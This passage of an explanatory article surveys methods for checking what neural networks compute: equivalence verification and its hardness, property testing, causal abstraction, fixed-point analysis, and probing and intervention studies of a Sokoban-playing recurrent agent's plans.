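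Their proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. They build a network that outputs 0 everywhere unless some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. Each satisfying assignment produces a bump of height 1/(n+1) at a point that encodes it. Deciding whether this network always agrees with one that outputs only 0 therefore requires deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is the standard example of a hard problem. If the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture, is true, even deciding whether such a network uses more than one linear formula takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

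*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking whether two networks always agree to within a chosen amount is just as hard as checking whether they always agree exactly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repairs a gap in an earlier proof of this kind and notes that a separate argument is needed when two classifiers must agree only on their top answer. Some cases are easier, and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an efficient test of equivalence for networks with a restricted "bottleneck" shape and weights that avoid special coincidences.

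These hardness results concern the worst case, and practical tools settle many particular cases. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for such tools, calculates limits on what each layer can produce. If the limits are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into cases, for example one where a certain unit is on and one where it is off, and calculates again. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. A typical task is to prove that no small change to one particular image alters how the network classifies it. Such a proof covers only that image and its near neighbours, out of 10^16,992 possible inputs.

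The network in the proof also differs from the program that runs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could both count as correct under the old rules, and that the new rules reduce the problem but don't remove it.

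A proof can also account for rounding. For one of its networks that read 16-bit strings, Astra proved, without running the network, that rounding could never shift the output by more than 3.55 × 10^-8. When the graders ran the network on all 65,536 strings, the largest error was 1.8 × 10^-11. The proven bound was about 2,000 times larger than that, but still below the permitted error of 10^-7.

### Sampling the weights instead of the inputs

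A less demanding approach is property testing, a branch of computer science that studies how to judge a large object by reading a small random part of it. The tester must accept objects that have a given property and reject those that are far from having it, but may give either answer for objects in between. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, apply this to neural networks. In their simplest case, the network has binary inputs and one hidden layer, and the question is whether it outputs 0 on every input. They show that answering this exactly is NP-hard.

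The tester picks some input units and hidden units at random and keeps only the small network connecting them. It lowers the small network's output slightly to allow for sampling error, and rejects the original network if any input to the small one still makes the output positive. A network counts as far from always outputting 0 if it would still give a nonzero output on more than a fraction δ of inputs, however a fraction ε of its weights were changed. For a fixed ε and a fixed risk of error, the number of weights the tester reads does not depend on the size of the network.

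Czumaj and Sohler give an example in which this works far better than trying random inputs. One group of input nodes raises the output, and another group, twice as large, lowers it. The network outputs 1 only if the number of active nodes in the first group is more than twice the number in the second. If the groups have 300 and 600 nodes, a random input has less than a 1 in 10^16 chance of producing a 1. As such networks grow, the expected number of random inputs needed to find a 1 rises exponentially, while the required sample of weights stays the same size.

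For now this result is theoretical. With ε and the risk of error both at 0.1, the proof's sample size is about 5 × 10^13 hidden units, more than any existing network has. The standard of closeness is also very loose. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every sufficiently large network of this kind is close either to one that always outputs 0 or to one that outputs 1 whenever any input is on. A network that does something unusual on a few rare inputs can count as close to always outputting 0, so the tester need not reject it. If the inputs that matter follow an unknown distribution, the number of queries has to grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs. Sampling also limits experiments on internal states, since researchers can record those states only on the inputs they run.

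### Proving that two disguised networks agree

Exact proofs of equivalence have recently become more practical for small networks. In November 2026, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani reported a task in which Astra received two disguised ReLU networks, each with three hidden layers of 256 units. Each of the 16 inputs could take any value between −1 and 1. Astra had to either prove that the networks agreed on every allowed input, in a form that a program could check, or give an input on which they differed. It succeeded in all 15 scored instances.

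With 768 units, each network could have up to 10^231 on-off patterns, too many for Astra to check one by one. It reduced each unit to an exact expression and merged units whose expressions were equal. When the networks agreed, their outputs reduced to the same expression, and when they didn't, Astra found an input on which their outputs differed.

This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which establish only that any fast method fails on some pairs of networks. These networks had weights written by a program and were regular enough to simplify with exact algebra. Trained networks may be much less regular. In another task, Astra had to judge which of ten proposed repairs brought a damaged photo classifier to within 8 percentage points of its healthy accuracy, and it passed only 2 of 27 scored instances. That task differs in kind because the answer depends on photographs that Astra never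 received.

The limits may also change quickly. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29 of 30 instances from tasks where Astra had done worst. The networks' small size is a more lasting reason for caution. The largest network with constructed weights had about 2.4 million parameters, the largest trained one had about 400,000, and none was a language model. These results do not establish that the same kind of proof would work for a network with billions of parameters.

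### No agreed table of correct outputs

Even a tester who overcame all of this and obtained a network's complete mapping would need something to compare it with. Each of the 64 sequences in He and colleagues' parity task had one right answer, so a complete test could show whether a network did the task. Someone must also specify the property that a verification tool checks. But there is no agreed table of correct outputs for planning or imagination.

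A solving program could list the best moves in every position of a puzzle. But the list would only record good play, and a network might match it without planning, by following excellent rules of thumb. Another network might form several possible futures, predict their consequences badly, and choose a poor move as a result. It would be planning by the definition that Bush and colleagues use, but it would fail the test.

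One could instead copy the table from a program that is known to plan, but it is not clear which program to choose, because programs that plan can have different tables. A program that looks three moves ahead will often choose differently from one that looks ten moves ahead, and two programs that look equally far ahead may value the same outcome differently.

Imagination is harder to test, because people don't even agree on what should count as an output. If someone asks you to imagine a beach, no particular beach is the correct answer, and you can do it without saying or drawing anything. A tester could ask a network for a picture of a beach and score whether it contains sand and water, but a program that retrieved a stored photograph would score just as well as one that constructed a new scene. The tester could require the picture to be new, but would then have to decide how different it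 must be from every stored picture. Two testers who chose different rules could test the network on every possible input and still disagree about whether it imagines, and no further output would settle which was right.

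## How can a cognitive function be checked as a sequence of internal steps?

If no set of outputs can settle whether a network plans or imagines, researchers have to look for the steps in its internal states. They first write the function as an ordered list of steps and work out what each step implies about the internal state, such as which information should appear and what should already be there when it does. It is best to make these predictions before looking at the network's states, because someone who looks first can find some sort of order in almost any set of numbers. The researchers then run the network on many inputs, record its state at every tick or layer, and check whether the predicted information appears in the predicted order.

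A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the researcher also disturbs one step and checks whether the later steps and the output change as the list implies. Finally, the researcher compares the network with cases where the steps should be missing, such as an untrained network of the same design, a probe that reads only the raw input, and a network that gets the same answers by a different process. Bush and colleagues used a procedure like this on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

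### Two agents on a ring

Suppose six squares, numbered 0 to 5, form a ring, so that square 0 lies between squares 1 and 5. An agent stands on square 0, a goal is on one of the other squares, and there may be a wall on one of the remaining four. The agent has to take the first step of the shortest open route to the goal. If both routes are open and equally long, it should go to square 1. This gives 25 cases, because each of the five goal squares allows four wall positions or no wall.

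Network A has one unit for each square. At tick 0 only the goal's unit is on. After that, a unit switches on if either neighbour was on at the previous tick, and then stays on, but a wall keeps its square's unit off:

h_i(t+1) = w_i × max(h_{i−1}(t), h_i(t), h_{i+1}(t))

Here h_i is the value of the unit for square i, and w_i is 0 if that square has a wall and 1 if it doesn't. An output unit records whether square 1 or square 5 lit up first, with ties going to square 1. The agent moves to the recorded square after tick 3.

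Network B has 25 units, one for each case. The input switches on the matching unit, which connects to the correct move. B also produces its move only after tick 3, so the two networks can't be told apart by their timing. They also have the same input-output mapping. For example, with the goal at 2 and no wall, both agents move to square 1.

The table shows what happens inside A in this case, first when nobody interferes and then when an experimenter holds unit 1 at zero throughout.

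| Tick | Units on in A | Units on in A with unit 1 silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Without interference, unit 1 comes on at tick 1 and the agent goes to square 1. If unit 1 is silenced, activity can still go the other way round, through units 3 and 4, and reach unit 5 at tick 3. The agent then turns the other way, although its input has not changed. The hypothesis also predicts how long the interference has to last. If the experimenter silences unit 1 only at tick 1, unit 2 switches it on at tick 2, still one tick before unit 5 comes on, and the agent goes to square 1 as usual.

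B has no such step to disturb, so silencing any one unit does not make it turn towards square 5. Silencing its unit for "goal at 2, no wall" leaves it without an answer, and silencing any of the other 24 changes nothing in this case.

A linear probe could miss this difference if it is tested on the same cases it was trained on. Each case has its own unit in B, so a probe trained on all 25 cases can learn any label for each one, including the number of ticks that activity would need to reach square 5. It would be right every time, even though nothing spreads in B. Testing the probe on cases left out of its training would reveal the problem, because it learns nothing about units that were never active during training.

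A third network could choose the move by adding a score for the goal's square to a score for the wall's square. Goals on squares 1 to 5 score −9, −3, −1, +1 and +9, and walls on squares 1 to 5 score +4, +2, 0, 0 and −2. If the total is positive, the agent moves to square 5, and otherwise to square 1. This rule gives the right move in all 25 cases. A linear probe could therefore read the move perfectly from the raw input, so finding the move in A's internal state would be no evidence of a search. A more informative test is to probe for an intermediate fact, such as how far activity has come, and check that it appears at the predicted tick.

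An untrained copy of A would also be a useful control. Each unit in A connects only to its neighbours, so activity might spread around the ring even if the connections had random strengths. If it did, the spreading in the trained network would still be real, but it would not be evidence that training had produced it.

The experiment shows which steps occur in A, but whether those steps count as planning depends on the definition. A compares two routes before the agent moves, and the comparison determines the move. Because A never represents either route as a sequence of actions, it is at best a borderline case of planning under the definition that Bush and colleagues use.

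### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Silencing a unit can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and the network's behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. An interchange intervention partly avoids this problem by using only values that the network produces on real inputs. Silencing unit 1 in the ring was in effect an interchange intervention, because the unit's value would also have been zero if there had been a wall on square 1.

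Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network N that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that N first adds x and y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. They express this as a small algorithm C with an intermediate variable S = x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), both N and C give 6. The experimenter then runs N on (4, 5, 6), copies the value at L, and inserts it at L while N is processing (1, 2, 3). If L holds the sum of the first two digits, N should now give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

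In general, for a base input a and a source input a′, the experimenter checks whether

N[L ← a′](a) = C[S ← a′](a)

The left side is the network's output on a when L is set to the value it takes on a′. The right side is the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to S. If the two sides are equal for every pair of inputs, and the same holds for the location that stores z, then C is a causal abstraction of N.

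One pair is not enough, because a different algorithm can give the same result. If the network instead added y and z first and L held that sum, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the output would still be 12 under the first hypothesis but 13 under the second. Three digits allow a thousand inputs and a million pairs, all of which a computer can test. With larger networks, researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the share on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this share interchange intervention accuracy and uses it to measure how good an approximate match is.

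Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a more general condition, which they propose as a requirement on any claim that a system carries out an algorithm:

τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(C_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result give the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. An ordinary test of behaviour covers only interventions that change the input.

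They also adopt three criteria for when a part of a network represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. Unit 1 in the ring meets all three. When it comes on at tick 1, there is an open route to the goal through square 1. The agent's move depends on the unit, and when the experimenter silences it, the network behaves as if there were a wall where there is none.

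In a trained network, the hardest part is usually finding which internal states hold the algorithm's intermediate results. In one task, a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. A network built by hand can do this with two units per pair, one holding max(0, x_1 − x_2) and the other max(0, x_2 − x_1), which are equal only when the objects are the same. But when researchers trained a network on the task, they found no set of individual units that matched the intermediate results. The algorithm fitted only after they rotated the axes, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of the units in a layer.

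A failed swap can mean that the network works differently from the proposed algorithm or that the experimenter looked in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that gets every answer right but fails the swaps under one proposed matching of units to variables. Successful swaps are also hard to interpret. Critics point out that, with no limit on how the algorithm's variables are translated into network states, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network.

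Geiger, Lu and their co-authors also tried the method on language, comparing BERT, a transformer, with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". Both networks scored above 99% on the training sentences, but on new ones BERT scored 88.5% and the BiLSTM 46.3%. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed an algorithm that works out how matching phrases relate and then combines the results. The BiLSTM showed no such structure. This fits the idea that BERT generalised because of the steps it had learned. However, the comparison covers only two networks, and they differ in many other ways, including BERT's earlier training on a large amount of other text.

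### Trajectories and fixed points

Some processes have no distinct intermediate values to swap. For example, a network may gradually build up evidence that is spread over hundreds of units. Researchers can treat the network's whole state as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The point moves as the network runs, and its path is called a trajectory.

To understand the trajectories, researchers look for places where the movement stops. A fixed point h* is a state that the network does not leave as long as its input stays at x:

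h* = F(h*, x)

If the state is a small distance d(t) away from a fixed point, the next distance is roughly

d(t+1) ≈ J d(t)

The Jacobian, J, is a table of how strongly each unit's next value depends on each unit's present value. Replacing F with J in this way is called linearisation. Along certain directions, J multiplies the disturbance by a number called an eigenvalue at each step. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the disturbance remains after ten steps. If it is 0.999, more than a third remains after a thousand steps, so the network can use that direction as a memory. If the eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, the disturbance grows.

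The toy network that counts 1s is the simplest case. With no input, its update rule is h(t+1) = h(t), so every state is a fixed point and the eigenvalue is exactly 1. Each new 1 moves the state along a line, and the state stays at its new position until the next 1.

David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced this kind of analysis for trained recurrent networks in *Opening the black box* (2013). Their example networks were trained to remember the positions of three on-off switches, generate sine waves or compute a moving average. The search for fixed points starts from many states and adjusts each state h to reduce the squared distance between it and the next state, F(h, x). The search can also end at states that still drift a little, which *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) calls slow points. That study started its search from 10,000 states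 the network had visited.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studied recurrent networks trained to judge whether a review was positive or negative. It used fixed points to test the hypothesis that the networks kept a running total of the evidence, much as the toy network does. If so, the fixed points should form a line that matches the direction the output depends on. Without input, the state should settle quickly onto this line and then stay put. Positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions, and the pushes should add up along the line.

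All four predictions held. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 fixed points lay along a curve. The slowest direction kept information for about a thousand words, while the average review had about 175. Words such as "amazing" and words such as "horrible" pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had little effect. In an untrained network, the states spread over many more dimensions. The results were similar for four kinds of recurrent network and three sets of reviews. However, the detailed analysis covers only the slowest direction, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect others to contribute too.

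*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which gives a theoretical reason to trust linearisation. The theorem guarantees that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear version close to a "hyperbolic" fixed point. A hyperbolic fixed point has no eigenvalues of size exactly 1, but a perfect memory needs one. For directions that store information, it is therefore safer to check the approximation directly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared its predictions with the real network's next states and found that the errors were small.

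Networks trained on the same task often arrive at the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely, according to the review article *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026). But the process can't be reliably inferred from the task alone, as Qian and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. In one of their tasks, a network receives two noisy signals and must add up the one selected by a cue. All their ordinarily trained networks used two lines of fixed points, one for each cue. Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty that applied when its internal activity could be used to predict an ordinary network's activity. It also learned the task, but its state oscillated, and it did not keep the total on a line of fixed points. For this network, the running-total hypothesis would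 have failed the first of the tests used on the review networks.

Untrained networks are an important control for this method. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, studied the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that runs for 50 ticks on each image before it classifies it. The network's memory changes at every tick, and so do its fixed points. Hannagan froze the memory at a given tick and let the rest of the network run until it settled at a fixed point, which it did in 3,055 of 3,072 trials. The network's actual state followed the moving fixed point one tick behind. Its average distance was 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

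The network's attracting fixed points come from its design, so they are not evidence that training taught it to head for a target. The untrained network had them too, as did a version with trained image processing and a random recurrent core. The typical size of the largest eigenvalue was 0.15 after training, 0.05 in the untrained network and 0.24 with the random core. Training did strengthen the network's tendency to amplify some disturbances briefly before they die away.

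This amplification suggested that activity passes down a chain of neurons, causing the waves of activity that others had seen in the network. If so, neurons further along the chain should reach their peak later. The structure behind this explanation was real, but Hannagan checked the order and found no such trend. The rank correlation was −0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### What counts as time in a transformer

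For a recurrent network, ticks give an obvious order in which to look for steps. A transformer has two such orders, one across its layers within a single pass and one across the tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes one after another.

A layer can use what the layer below computed for the current token and earlier ones, but a higher layer's results can reach a lower layer only through the token that the model writes. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can follow one another without passing through written text. An experimenter looking for a workflow has to specify the layer and token where each step should occur. For example, a step at layer 20 of one token can affect layer 5 of the next only through the written token.

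A feed-forward network can have a workflow too, since a layer-by-layer copy of a recurrent network goes through the same steps and responds to interventions in the same way. Suppose we copied network A into four layers, one for each tick from 0 to 3, with an output that reads squares 1 and 5 in every layer. With the goal at 2 and unit 1 silenced in every layer, activity would still pass through 3, 4 and 5, and the output would still switch. But on a ring of 100 squares, activity can take 97 ticks to arrive, and a four-layer network has too few layers for that. It would have to use another method or, if it could write, write down its progress and read it back.

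*Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the network receives a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to give their final order. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task in a single pass for lists of every length. A transformer can compute more if it writes out intermediate results or has a recurrent block, which applies the same layers repeatedly. With a recurrent block, it is more natural to count each repetition as a step than each layer.

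In their experiments, adding such a block raised accuracy on long lists within the training range from 14.7% to 21.8% with one set of rearrangements and from 58.1% to 72.5% with another. On lists longer than any in training, every version was right only about 6 to 8% of the time. Repetition lets a network take more steps, but it does not ensure that training will find a procedure that keeps working on longer lists.

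### Unit tests for concepts

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) was an early attempt to turn such checks into a standard set of tests. It showed that a network can pass most of them and still fail the decisive one. Lovering and Pavlick started from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that complex concepts are built from simpler ones, which act as causes in thinking. They made 18 classes of image by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of smooth-edged ovals. They then ran four tests on five image networks.

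Lovering and Pavlick first tested whether a network's labels depended on the right visual features, and the networks were right about 98% of the time. They then tested whether one probe could recognise a simple concept, such as "horizontal", in classes absent from the probe's training. Accuracy was around 75% even when the probe's training examples of each concept came from only one class. Third, they removed one simple concept from the internal state and checked whether the probes could no longer find it but could still find the others. The networks largely passed this test too.

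The fourth test was whether the concepts had any effect. If the experimenter removes the information about layout, a network should no longer be able to tell a dax from a class that differs only in layout. All five networks failed. They still told the two apart far more often than chance, so their labels must have depended on something other than the removed information.

Lovering and Pavlick considered whether the steps might be spread across layers, with simple concepts appearing first and the network combining them later. Probes could recognise the simple concepts in earlier layers than the full classes, and the error rates roughly matched. But if the later step depends on the earlier one, the individual mistakes should match as well, so a network that mistakes an oval for a rectangle should give the label for the rectangle class. For most of the networks, the mistakes agreed only weakly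 until the final layer, and the order in which the concepts and classes appeared does not by itself establish that one caused the other.

They were right to treat this as inconclusive, because their method could remove only information that a linear probe can read, and the reported results come from removing a single direction. The concept may have survived elsewhere in a form the networks could use. Researchers have since developed better ways to intervene, so the 2022 result is a poor guide to what current methods would find in the same networks.

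### A four-part battery for reasoning

*Where Cognition Lives* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether a network reasons by applying four conditions. The task must require sequential steps, the network's changing state must carry the content of the computation, the decision when to stop must use information about the computation's progress, and the procedure must extend to greater depth. The tests used small transformers with a recurrent block that runs for up to 24 ticks, again on lists of rearrangements.

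They consider the second condition the most important and tested it by swapping states. Partway through a run, they replaced the network's state with its state on a different list, the donor. The final answer then matched the donor's in 83 to 92% of cases and never reverted to the original list's answer. The accuracy of a readout of the content also rose over the ticks, from about 50% to between 85 and 89%.

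The swap is good evidence that the network's answer depends on the state and is not worked out again from the input, but it is weaker evidence about which steps the network takes. If the state held only the result of the rearrangements so far, and the network read the remaining ones from the input, the swap should have produced a mixture of the donor's early rearrangements and the original list's later ones. The network gave the donor's answer instead, which suggests that the state already held everything needed to finish the donor's list. Swapping the whole state of network B would also transfer its answer, even though B takes no intermediate steps. To identify the steps, an experimenter would have to swap a smaller part of the state and predict a specific mixed answer, as in the test with three digits.

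Arrabal-Campos and colleagues fixed the battery's twelve combinations of test and setting, with pass marks, before seeing the results, and all twelve failed at first. One earlier measurement was misleading because scores had reached their ceiling. The passing figures came from a second round of certification, after the researchers applied remedies they had also specified in advance. Even then, one set of rearrangements failed the condition that the task needs successive steps, and the other met it in only two of three training runs. Setting the remedies in advance limits the room to choose a convenient result, but a pass on the second attempt is still weaker evidence than a pass on the first. The companion paper on the internal field reports low accuracy on lists beyond the training range, which also makes the fourth condition look doubtful for networks of this kind.

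The stopping condition passed with scores of 0.79 to 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5, so the network's stopping was related to how each run was going. A later experiment in the same paper tested whether this relationship affects performance. In twelve trained networks, each list was given the stopping pattern that the network had used for another list, with the average number of ticks kept the same. The networks' score, a form of accuracy that counts some lists more than others, fell by only 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, so on these tasks it hardly mattered which list got which stopping pattern.

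## Do networks trained to play puzzle and board games plan their moves?

Researchers have looked for planning most closely in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled board and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can ruin a level many moves later. Research levels usually have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 playing area. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that a fast general method for solving it would also solve every problem that a computer can handle with a modest amount of memory.

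In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues trained an agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The version that later researchers studied has three recurrent layers, each keeping 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the layers update their numbers one after another and repeat this cycle until they have completed three rounds, called ticks. In one update, a square's new numbers depend mostly on the old numbers of that square and its immediate neighbours, although the network also uses a summary of the whole board. The numbers carry over from one move to the next. The agent is model-free and learned from rewards for finishing levels and putting boxes on targets, with a small penalty for every step.

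### Performance and thinking time

After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a model of the game, solved 84% under the same conditions. DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues got the result that most suggests planning when they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it ran more ticks on an unchanged board. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. A program that searches through possible futures should also benefit from extra time.

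An agent that relies on rules of thumb might also benefit from extra ticks. Suppose it had learned not to push a box into the entrance of a corridor when another box lies at the far end. Each square exchanges information mainly with its neighbours, so information about the far box would need several ticks to reach the entrance. Extra ticks would then help the agent apply its rule without forming a plan. Rules of thumb could also account for the other results.

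### Reading the agent's plans

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and looked in its internal states for evidence of their three conditions for planning: that an agent forms plans, that it evaluates them and that they influence its actions.

The experimenters guessed that the agent would store a plan square by square, and they looked for two pieces of information about each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the experimenters could fill them in only after the level had ended.

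The smallest probes that Bush and colleagues trained use only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. With five possible answers, such a probe has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to work out a route through a level. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave it would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore averaged the F1 score over the five answers. The F1 score for an answer is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that answer and seldom gives it wrongly. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Giving them a patch of 3 by 3 squares hardly helped, so the information about a square seems to be stored at that square.

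The comparison with the raw board is a fairly easy test to pass, because a single square shows only a wall, a box or a piece of floor, and no probe could predict much from that. The comparison does make it unlikely that the probes computed the answers themselves, but it cannot show that the agent uses the information.

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often for several boxes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both ends until the two searches meet. Most planning programs in reinforcement learning search only forward.

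The arrows also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, they first marked the shortest route for pushing a box to a target, down through a corridor. That push would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side of the box it needed to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. In other levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after play had begun, and a new route appeared in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suspect that the agent treats some plans as complete and searches no further. They chose these examples to illustrate patterns and built the levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often the agent revises a plan in ordinary play.

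Two further tests measured how the agent's plan forms. In the first, the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent later did. The second test used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the near box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed one, two and three extra steps to do so for corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares. In the published examples with the longest corridors, the decoded path gradually extended back from the far end, and the agent's planned push changed once the path reached the entrance. A search that works backward would produce this delay.

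### Changing the plan from outside

To test whether these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into the agent's state. Adding a probe's weights w_k for an answer k to the numbers g that the agent keeps for a square should make the agent treat k as the answer there:

g′ = g + w_k

The experimenters built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels they tried to redirect the agent's path, and in another the path of a box. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size. The table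 gives the success rates in per cent for changes made in each layer.

| Change to the agent's state | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, trained weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random weights did surprisingly well in most columns, so part of the effect probably comes from any disturbance to the short route. For the agent's path, their success also varied widely between random sets, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. The trained weights still did much better, most clearly in the third layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows on other squares changed too, as if the agent had formed a new plan around the altered squares. However, the experimenters added "never"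 to the short route at every step, not just once, which held the agent to the long route throughout.

They also tracked the agent through its first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode its plans, the more it gained from thinking time. This is only a correlation within one training run, and many things improve together as a network learns.

### Pacing to gain time

Handmade levels with two clear routes are much simpler than ordinary Sokoban levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used similar probes on a DRC agent playing hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box movements could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

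Changing the plan was harder here. When the experimenters tried to make the agent push a box in a different direction, they succeeded 49.3% of the time. Some of those directions would have left the box stuck, and the agent tended not to push it that way. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked without leaving the box stuck. For the agent's own path, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, compared with more than 90% in the handmade levels.

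The two results are compatible. In the handmade levels, the agent had to walk to a distant region before it could push anything, so its path was the only thing to change. In a hard level, the agent takes most of its steps to get behind a box, and changing only its path leaves the plan for the box in place. Mistakes in the decoded plans had also led Bush and colleagues to suspect that the agent first decides where the boxes should go and then plans its own steps to fit.

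Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Although every step reduces the reward, they proposed that training had encouraged this behavior because it gives the network more ticks before a move that cannot be undone. Most of the circles began within the first five steps of a level, when mistakes do the most harm. On hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded plan was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at comparable moments when the agent was not circling. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 at other times.

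They tested the explanation by giving the agent extra time without circling. Six forced pauses at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When they replaced each circle with a pause of the same length, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. A few circles may be accidents, but these results are hard to explain unless the agent usually gains something from the extra computation.

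Pacing also suggests why extra thinking time helps. On levels that the agent could solve only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and pausing six times prevented this mistake.

### Path channels and the weights that build plans

A probe combines many numbers, and some of them may merely accompany the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could interpret many of the network's channels without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels because these hold the future movements of boxes, the agent, or both. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to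 the right. The other 37 mostly hold the next move, the positions of targets and boxes, or nothing the researchers could interpret.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two plans for one square. If one box must move right across a square and another must later move down across it, the network keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, then moves it to a short-term one.

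To check the classification, the researchers wiped the stored values of chosen channels at every step and let the network recompute them from the current board, so those channels could not carry anything over from earlier steps. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies on what the path channels store, although the loss from wiping the other group is too large to ignore.

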